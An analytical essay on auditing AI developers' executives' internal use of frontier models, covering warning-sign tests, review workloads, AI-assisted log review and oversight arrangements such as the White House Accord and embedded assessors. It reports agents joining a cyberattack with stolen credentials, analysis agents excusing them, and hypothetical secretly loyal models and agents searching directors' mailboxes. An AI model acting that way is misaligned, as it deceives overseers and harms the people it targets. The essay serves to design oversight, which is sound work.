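Even with a complete record, reviewers have to decide which queries and jobs to examine and what would count as misuse. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes that developers log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. It focuses mainly on models that scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue their own goals. Reviewers of executives would search the same logs for misuse in which the models did what the executives asked. All three audit tests can be adapted for this, though each works less well here than in a financial audit.

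### Choosing queries by warning signs

These are possible counterparts to the warning signs for journal entries:

| Warning sign | Why it might indicate misuse | A common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The query went to an unreleased model or one with reduced safeguards | The model may be more capable than the public ones, or may comply with requests that they refuse | The company is testing the model |
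| The person rarely uses such access | An executive may be avoiding the staff who normally do this work | The executive is trying out a new model |
| The project code is missing where the company requires one | No project manager will see the work | Somebody forgot to enter it |
| Someone approved the use afterwards | The approver could no longer prevent it | An outage at 3 a.m. left no time to ask |
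| The activity came close to a board vote | An executive may be trying to manipulate the directors | Executives prepare papers for every board meeting |

How suspicious a query or compute job looks depends on who ran it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) explains that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking-related abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A researcher who queries such a model is probably doing their job, but a finance chief who queries one at midnight is more unusual.

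Reviewers need to know what is normal for each executive, much as the PCAOB suggests that auditors learn the type, number and value of the entries a company typically makes. An executive could make using a model without safeguards look normal by doing it every day, just as Enron made strange deals look routine by repeating them.

Timing is harder to use here than in accounting, because a financial year ends on a known date but a fight over who runs the company can start at any time. Reviewers would need the board's calendar, including votes that were proposed and then dropped, and they should get it from the company secretary instead of the chief executive's office.

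Checking for round numbers is not useful for compute jobs. Invoices seldom come to exactly $40,000, but engineers often ask for round numbers of chips, such as 400. It is more useful to check for sizes just below an approval limit. If jobs above 10,000 chip-hours need a second approval, five jobs of 9,800 chip-hours deserve scrutiny, which HealthSouth's small asset additions never got.

A false journal entry leaves a wrong balance, and a supplier or bank often has records that contradict it. When an executive asks a model how to discredit a critic, there is no wrong balance to find and no supplier or bank to check with, so reviewers have to rely much more on the text of the query and on what happened to the answer.

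### Asking what an unusual job was for

Compute jobs are fewer and larger than queries, so reviewers can spend hours on each unusual one. They could start with five questions, answered here for the 20,000 chip-hour contract-drafting experiment that a chief executive started through an assistant. The answers are invented.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the job? | The approval record and its time | Nobody, since jobs of this size don't need approval |
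| What was it for? | The original instruction, the training data and the code | To see whether a small model could draft contracts |
| What did it produce? | The new model, identified by its fingerprint | A model that drafts simple contracts fairly well |
| Who received the output? | Records of who opened or copied the files | The assistant and the company's lawyers |
| Did the board know? | Board papers from the company secretary | No, and it had no reason to |

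Two of these answers would look bad for a larger job but are harmless here. A job of the same size and stated purpose would be much more worrying if its training data included thousands of examples of a model putting the chief executive's wishes above company policy.

The comparison with the financial test holds best for linked transactions, such as the furniture maker's sale and repurchase of its warehouse. At an AI developer, an administrator might remove a model's safeguards on Friday evening and restore them on Monday morning. The settings would look normal before and after the weekend, so reviewers would have to examine the removal, the weekend's jobs and the restoration together.

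Auditors ask whether the other party to a transaction can pay, but a compute job usually has no other party. Reviewers can instead run the model the job produced and see whether it does what the executive said it was for. However, a model that drafts contracts well, as promised, could still have a hidden purpose. Forethought warns that secret loyalties could be very difficult to detect, and recommends examining the training data and code as well as the model.

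Reviewers could also act sooner than auditors, who mostly examine transactions after they happen. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research inference workload, including those that generate data for training and evaluation. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is fast enough to stop a suspicious job while someone asks about it, provided that whoever decides to stop it doesn't need permission from the executive who started it.

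### Comparing requests with what followed

Reviewers can check some of executives' claims against what happened later, as auditors do with estimates. These include claims about how much compute a project needs or how long an emergency exception to the usual rules will last.

Suppose one executive's office asks for 16 emergency exceptions in a year, each for two days of access to a model without safeguards.

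| Quarter | Exceptions | Days requested | Days the access lasted | Exceptions with a documented emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 21 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 95 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 32 | 170 | 9 |

The access lasted more than five times as long as the office had requested, and seven of the exceptions have no documented emergency. Administrators may have forgotten to switch the access off, which the reviewers can test by checking how the office used the extra 138 days. The company has a sloppy process if nobody used the model in that time, but if the office ran forty sessions on subjects unrelated to any emergency, the reviewers should read all of them.

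As with accounting estimates, auditors should judge each request by what the executive knew at the time. An exception made for a suspected cyberattack is reasonable even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

Compute requests are harder to judge, partly because many honest experiments fail or use twice the expected compute. Errors in either direction could also benefit the executive, whereas a low estimate of bad debts always raises that year's profit. An executive might overstate the compute a project needs in order to have spare chips, or understate it to stay below an approval limit. Six errors in one direction would therefore mean little unless the reviewers had a reason to find that direction suspicious.

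A better check is to compare an executive's compute request with the list of jobs run. If the executive obtained 50,000 chip-hours for safety tests and the tests used 20,000, someone should be able to account for the other 30,000.

### One quarter's queries

Suppose a developer's executives and their assistants, 40 people in all, send 60,000 queries in a quarter, including those from agents acting for them. That is about 23 per person per working day. If the warning signs flag 1.5% of the queries, or 900, one person spending five minutes on each would need 75 hours, about two weeks, to read them.

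If 40 of the 900 need a closer look and each takes three hours, the follow-up adds 120 hours to the 75 spent reading. The total of 195 hours is only about five weeks of one person's time.

Developers monitor their AI agents on a much larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. At that rate, people would probably read none of the 900 flagged queries. But executives are few enough that a developer could have a person read every flagged query.

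One of the 900 came from the finance chief, who, two nights before a board meeting, gave an unreleased model a plan to spend $2 billion on chips and asked for the strongest objections to it. The query had three warning signs: the model was unreleased, the finance chief had hardly used it before, and the board was about to vote. The query's text doesn't show whether the finance chief wanted to fix the plan's weaknesses or hide them.

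The permissions log shows that the company had opened the model to the whole finance team a week earlier, with prior approval. The reviewer then gets the board papers from the company secretary and finds that they include the model's four main objections and the finance chief's replies. The reviewer closes the case after 40 minutes. If the objections had been in an earlier draft but not in the final one, the reviewer would have had good reason to continue.

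In another query, only 31 words long, the chief executive's chief of staff told an agent without safeguards to read two independent directors' messages and suggest what might make each of them resign. The logged purpose was "persuasion safety test", and the chief executive approved the query two days later.

The head of safety testing says the team had not planned any such test. The session record shows that the agent opened 212 messages in the directors' company mailboxes and saved a report to a folder that only the chief executive and the chief of staff could open. The chief of staff, interviewed alone, says the chief executive wanted "background" on the directors. The chief executive says it was a safety test, but access records show that the chief executive opened the report four times and never sent it to the safety team.

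The reviewers conclude that the stated purpose was false, that the search broke the company's policy on AI use, and that the chief executive approved the search afterwards and read the result. They can't establish who had the idea, because the only evidence of the original instruction is the chief of staff's word. They report these findings to the independent directors, then recheck every query that has the same approver or folder, including those they had already cleared.

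### Deciding what counts as serious

The reviewers could call the search a breach only because the company had a written policy against it. No rules comparable to those for accounting cover what a chief executive may ask a model. When a company records a debt of $10,000 but owes $50,000, auditors can compare the two figures and use accounting rules written by outsiders to determine which one belongs in the accounts.

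A reviewer who checked only whether each query was legal would let through legal but unethical orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer applies the same standard to an AI system, training it to follow any legal instruction after managers argue that further ethical limits would harm productivity. The system would then obey such orders, possibly including one to insert secret loyalties into the next generation of models.

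A use policy would have to say which uses the company forbids, which need approval beforehand and which need no approval. Forethought's recommended rules for models are a starting point, but the policy would also need rules for people, for instance on searching colleagues' messages. The board should approve any changes so that the chief executive can't rewrite the policy to permit a past breach, and reviewers should judge each query by the version in force when it was run.

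Even with a policy, reviewers need some equivalent of materiality. Auditors can add misstatements together, so three $10,000 errors that all raise profit overstate it by $30,000, but reviewers can't add up queries in this way. Ranking queries and jobs by compute wouldn't help, because a request to find a journalist's source uses almost no compute, while an approved training run might use 500,000 chip-hours and harm nobody.

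A simple scale could rank them by consequences and concealment instead:

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An executive plans a holiday with an unreleased model | Remind the executive of the policy |
| Serious | An executive repeatedly uses a model without safeguards and without approval | Examine all of that executive's use of the model |
| Grave | An executive has a model search for a journalist's source, or trains one to be secretly loyal | Report it immediately, however little compute it used |

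Reviewers should move a query up the scale if its stated purpose was false, even if the query was fairly harmless. The IAASB similarly treats even a trivial fraud by a senior manager as ordinarily material.

Many cases will still be hard to classify. Asking a model for the best arguments to win a board vote is ordinary preparation for a chief executive, but asking which director has money troubles isn't. Asking it to predict each director's vote from what they said at earlier meetings falls somewhere in between. To check how vague their policy is, reviewers could have two people grade the same 50 queries separately. If the two disagree on 15, the company should rewrite the policy before it accuses anyone.

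### Using AI to read the logs

The warning signs mostly come from information about a query, such as who sent it and to which model, so they would miss an executive who asked an ordinary released model for help with something the policy forbids. An AI model could read the other 59,100 queries, which nobody will read by hand, and the flagged agent sessions, which may be far too long for a five-minute review.

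The best evidence on how well this works comes from an investigation of AI agents. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the amount of text to 10,000 typical novels. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI.

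These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. It also expects that it missed other errors, so its examples can't be used to calculate an error rate.

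The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, a mistake that would matter especially in audits of executives. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis agent failed to call this malicious or deceptive. A second analysis agent thought the first might have been too harsh, because the attacking agent had "approval from the board", which was a message board where the attacking agents coordinated.

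An AI reviewer with that habit might read "persuasion safety test" in the chief of staff's query and believe it. Human auditors make the same mistake when they accept a manager's explanation without checking it. A partial remedy is to have the AI reviewer list the evidence for the stated purpose and the source of each piece, so that a person can see when all of it came from the executive.

#### Relying on the developer's own model

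GPT-5.6 Sol was an odd choice for investigating the incident, because some of the agents involved also ran on it. METR noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. The investigators also depended on OpenAI to turn off safeguards that interfered with analysing cyberattacks, and to raise their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. OpenAI cooperated, but a chief executive whose own queries were under review might delay such help.

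The danger is greater if the executive can influence how the company trains its models. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive could clear every query the executive makes and give a plausible reason each time. Reviewers could instead use an older version, checked against a saved fingerprint, or run a freely downloadable model on their own machines. Either would probably be less capable than the developer's best model. Reviewers could also use two unrelated models and have a person read every case where the models disagree. This would cost more, but the executive would have to corrupt both models.

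#### What the published figures leave out

Developers have published some figures on how well their monitors catch misbehaving agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that outsiders can't judge the monitoring from these figures. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, made-up transcripts containing harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard a flag before any person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything that employees had flagged independently, but this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

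Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 synthetic attacks, automatic filters discard 40 of those, and human reviewers recognise 40 of the remaining 50. The monitor detects 90% of the attacks, but the whole process catches only 40%. GovAI wants developers to report how many attacks get through each stage and how long detection takes. Speed would matter for executives' queries too, because finding the chief of staff's query in April would be of little use if the directors had already resigned in February.

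*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could check how many flags the filters discard and how the developer handled earlier flags. It warns that the findings may soon be outdated because developers keep changing their monitoring.

Reviewers of executives' activity would need to plant their own synthetic cases in a copy of the log, because a monitor that is good at detecting an agent sabotaging its task may not flag an agent that searches a director's mailbox as instructed. GovAI similarly says that a detection rate is informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

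False alarms also take time to review. Reading queries is a different task from testing a ledger, but at the 3.7% false-alarm rate from the garden tool company's ledger, an AI reviewer would add almost 2,200 false alarms from the 59,100 queries that the warning signs had not flagged. Reading them would take about 182 hours, more than twice as long as reading the original 900.

People should also read a random sample of the queries the AI clears. If they read 100 and find no misuse, almost 3% of all cleared queries could still be misuse, or up to about 1,700 in this quarter. A sample of 100 would expose an AI reviewer that misses a lot of misuse, but it would almost certainly miss a single 31-word request about two directors.

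## Who could test AI executives' use, and with what authority

Reviewing executives' flagged queries would take one person about five weeks a quarter, so a developer could easily afford a reviewer. Finding a suitable one would be harder, because the reviewer must be able to open the chief executive's records, understand what a model did with them, and report it without losing their job.

### What the financial auditor already covers

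Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft are listed in the United States, so their auditors must already run the three override tests every year. Anthropic has been preparing to list there too. Basu (2026) describes a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share offering in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and reports that OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

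At an AI developer, financial auditors check that the chips in the accounts exist, that the company has recorded its cloud bills in the right year, and that the computer systems that feed the ledger work properly. They have little reason to ask what the chips were used for. Suppose a chief executive uses 500,000 chip-hours to train a model that is secretly loyal to the chief executive. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the job costs $1.5 million. The company records that amount as research expense, the amount matches the supplier's invoice, and the reported profit is correct. An auditor could pick that entry, trace it to its documents and find nothing wrong. The chief of staff's search of two directors' mailboxes would be even harder to find this way, because it cost almost nothing.

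Some misuse does affect the accounts. If an executive ran a private business on the company's chips, the auditors might find an undisclosed related party, or a personal benefit that a listed company has to report as part of the executive's pay. Misuse might also lead to a lawsuit large enough to need a reserve. Section 10A obliges the auditors to pursue a possible illegal act, however small, but they would have to come across it while looking for something else.

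### Findings or an opinion

A company could separately hire an accounting firm to examine its executives' use of AI. The firm could do this in two quite different ways.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant settle on the exact steps. The accountant carries them out and reports the results without judging them. In an assurance engagement, the accountant decides how much evidence to gather, measures it against criteria and gives a conclusion.

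| | Agreed-upon procedures | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Compare the number of queries in the log with the separate count for each month, and trace 60 flagged queries to their approvals | Determine whether executives followed the board's policy on AI use |
| A possible result | The counts differed by 50 in March, and four of the 60 queries had no approval | In the accountant's opinion, executives followed the policy in all material respects |
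| Who decides what the result means | The reader | The accountant |

An opinion is more useful to a director who doesn't have time to interpret a list of exceptions. But an accountant can give one only if the criteria are clear enough for competent people to apply them in much the same way. If two reviewers often grade the same query differently, the policy isn't clear enough to support an opinion. Accountants can already check counts, approvals and changes to permissions, so agreed-upon procedures are the sensible place to start.

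Agreed-upon procedures are weak if the chief executive's office negotiates them, because it will know exactly what the accountant will examine and can leave out anything awkward. HealthSouth's staff, by contrast, had to work out the auditors' threshold for themselves. The independent directors should therefore settle the procedures and let the accountant choose the sample without telling management.

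A middle option is limited assurance, in which the accountant does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a breach. Readers could easily misread such a report, because an accountant who did very little checking could also report finding nothing.

### Four candidates

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Broad and all year round, unless managers restrict it | Knows the company, but may need AI specialists | Weak, since its staff are employees | To the board |
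| Financial auditor, separately engaged | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on records and evidence, weaker on models | Detailed rules and a regulator, but the company pays | To the board, plus its existing legal duties |
| Specialist AI assessor | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on models, often weaker on controls | Varies, with no common rules | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes including publication |
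| Regulator | Whatever the law allows | Would have to hire it | Independent of the company, but not of the government | Could compel answers and impose penalties |

Internal audit is the obvious choice for the routine work, because internal auditors are on site all year and could reconcile the chip-hours every month and notice when someone turned the logging off. A paper from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm that certifies AI agents, describes the usual arrangement. The people who deploy a system assess it first, a separate function challenges their assessment, and internal audit then checks whether the whole process works. Outside assurance comes after that. WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found the fraud there, but they had to ignore the finance chief's request to wait. It would be unwise to design a system that depends on auditors defying an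 executive.

The financial auditor has more protection, but much of it comes from the company's need for an audit opinion and wouldn't automatically extend to a separate report on AI use. US rules also bar a listed company's auditor from taking over its internal audit work or acting as its management. The auditor could test the query records, but should not design the logging system and then vouch for it.

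Specialist assessors can test whether a new model has a hidden loyalty, which most accountants can't. They are less used than accountants to asking who approved something and whether the approver knew the facts, so a mixed team seems better than either profession alone.

A regulator wouldn't depend on the company for its fee or its access, but it would let a government see the private deliberations of people whose technology the government may badly want. Forethought's coup scenarios involve heads of state as well as chief executives, and an official who could read an AI executive's queries would have material for blackmail. So it would probably be safer for a regulator to set the rules, inspect the testers and receive serious findings than to hold the logs itself.

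The most plausible division of labour is for internal audit to maintain and reconcile the record and an outside team to choose what to read in it, with both reporting to independent directors. As of December 2026, the main developers have promised part of that structure, but for a different purpose.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes the four layers of controls and audits that each company accepted:

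1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensure that models don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

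None of the four layers mentions executives' own use. The first concerns what models do, and the others check the first. The agent that searched the two directors' mailboxes did exactly what it was told. A developer could argue that a model helping one executive against the board isn't properly aligned, and extend its controls accordingly, but the Accord doesn't require this.

The fourth layer would still be valuable for testing executives because it gives outside assessors a route to independent directors, roughly as the audit committee does for financial auditors. A committee that already receives reports on the models could ask the same assessors to examine executives' queries. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings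 to add executives' use to the standards.

How much the committee could do depends on who controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, holds a majority of its shareholder votes and can replace its directors. Members of a committee there could meet every formal test of independence and still know that the person they were investigating could remove them.

The Accord originally had no dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House announced some on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

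A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to test. Hiring early can help, because the auditor can point out that a standard is too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write the standards may later be reluctant to criticise them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

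Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* points out that the White House announced no way of enforcing the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". An auditor who finds a problem and can't persuade the board to act has no equivalent of Section 10A to rely on.

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the Accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore satisfy the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then reports favourably on them. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to have their own work independently reviewed.

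Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would probably bring it business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor's call for rules, is open about its commercial motive and argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both auditors' commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the particular qualifications they propose. The gap remains, though, because the layer about outside auditors, as published, uses "independent" without explaining it.

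### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the Accord by letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it was giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

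Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the arrangement, quotes the main terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not reveal what was removed.

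In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its post on the first phase of embedded assessments. A short delay rarely matters much for a study of model behaviour. But if the finding is that the chief executive has been looking for ways to make directors resign, a six-week delay could give the executive enough time to succeed.

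Two METR publications from November 5 illustrate how redaction can limit what a reviewer publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the researchers could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment it could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR could disclose that redactions had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

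METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor with this kind of access can evidently contradict the company it assesses, even if readers can't check all the reasons.

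Neither arrangement is about executives. Employee-like access is generous for studying models, but most employees can't read the chief executive's queries, so an assessor with the same access as the risk team might not be able to either. The agreement would have to grant access to those records explicitly.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Both groups have a desk and a laptop inside the company, but US law also lets a national bank's examiners examine all of its affairs and question its officers under oath. METR's researchers work under a contract, which a chief executive who disliked their questions could presumably let lapse.

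### What AI laws add

California, New York and the European Union have rules for the most advanced AI developers. None of these rules require anyone to test what executives ask the models, though each jurisdiction's rules include provisions that a tester could use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models and explain how the company uses third parties to assess risk. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. But the law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, which might eventually include secretly loyal models but wouldn't include spying on two directors.

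SB 53's whistleblower rules come closer to addressing override. Large developers must give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report certain dangers and violations, and must share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any officer accused of wrongdoing. Such a rule could have helped at HealthSouth when Diana Henze complained, but SB 53's rules protect only a small group of employees and cover only some kinds of misconduct.

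New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles the California law, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and places an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That department already examines banks, so it has experience inspecting companies whose managers would rather not be inspected.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to protect their models against insiders and to make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for giving the board assurance about the company's risk management. In many cases they must also use independent external evaluators. Meta declined to sign. The code is about large-scale risks to society, so a company could follow it fully without ever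 reviewing an executive's queries.

Some recent proposals for auditing AI developers go further and would have auditors assess the whole organisation, including its internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions. They would also set out levels of assurance so that readers know how much an audit can establish. A test of executives' use would fit naturally into an audit that broad, but not into one that examines a single model before release.

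### Privacy, privilege and secrecy

Executives have good reasons to object to a stranger reading their queries. Some of those reasons apply to any employee's logs, but executives handle more secrets than most.

European data protection law requires monitoring of identifiable staff to be proportionate, which rules out letting a team browse the log for anything interesting. The company could encrypt the text and let reviewers unlock a query only when a warning sign or a random draw selects it. It should also tell executives in advance how this works and record every query the reviewers open. In the example quarter, reviewers would read the 900 flagged queries and a small sample of the rest, so no person would read the great majority of the 60,000. Executives could also avoid using the company's restricted models for private matters.

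Legal privilege is a harder problem for outside testing. US law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, but showing them to an outsider can end the protection. American courts have mostly held that disclosure to an outside auditor does end it, though they have often been more lenient about material lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. A developer being sued over its agents could therefore damage its defence by letting an assessor see the general counsel's queries.

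The independent directors could have their own lawyer check the queries that executives claim are privileged before the reviewers see them. If executives marked 80 of the 900 flagged queries as privileged and the lawyer agreed on 65, the other 15 would go to the reviewers, who would report that 65 were withheld. Privilege over the company's legal advice belongs to the company, so an executive generally can't use it to keep the board from seeing a query. Privilege also doesn't protect a request for help in committing a crime or fraud. Congress has let banks show privileged documents to their regulators without losing the protection against anyone else, and it could do the same for AI auditors.

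Reviewers can partly protect trade secrets by working on the company's machines and taking no copies away, as METR's researchers largely do at Anthropic. Publication is harder, given how much METR had to leave out. Findings about executives should be easier to publish, since "an executive used a model without safeguards on 14 occasions without approval" gives a competitor almost no useful information. But a right to redact privileged material would matter more here than in a study of model capabilities, because a chief executive in trouble consults lawyers. The board should get the complete version even if the public gets a redacted one.

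### Chilled use and chosen auditors

Executives who know that someone may read their queries might stop asking useful ones. The finance chief who asked an unreleased model for the strongest objections to a $2 billion plan was doing what a board should want, but the next one may not bother if it means being interviewed about the query. Others could switch to a competitor's chatbot, though they would lose access to the restricted models.

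The test is meant to deter some queries. How many innocent ones it also deters depends largely on how the reviewers behave. The finance chief's case needed no interview and no report to the board. Reviewers who demanded an explanation for every odd query would discourage much more legitimate use. A company could measure part of the effect by comparing how often executives use the models before and after testing begins, but it couldn't tell which of the missing queries were innocent. I expect even a well-run programme to deter a meaningful amount of legitimate use, and the Desai proposals don't reduce that loss because they address the quality of the assessor.

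The last objection, from outside the company, is that a developer that chooses and pays the people who test its chief executive can choose undemanding ones. Anthropic is also working with Accenture as an evaluator, for instance, and the two have a business partnership to sell AI services. An assessor should disclose such a relationship and a board should consider it, though it doesn't show that Accenture's work is poor.

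Financial auditing has long had the same conflict and has reduced it without eliminating it. The independent directors of an AI developer could use its methods by appointing the assessor themselves, fixing the fee and term in advance, and announcing any early dismissal with the assessor's own account of the reasons. An assessor with a three-year contract and a guaranteed fee has much less to fear from an angry chief executive than one who needs a renewal every quarter.

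None of this would be enough at a company whose chief executive controls the board. Someone outside the company would have to choose the assessor, perhaps a regulator that assigns one from an approved list, with all the developers paying into a common fund. A law would have to set up this arrangement and give the assessor a right to see the records. Without that right, the company could accept the assessor but refuse to open the log, much as WorldCom refused to let Andersen see its ledger.
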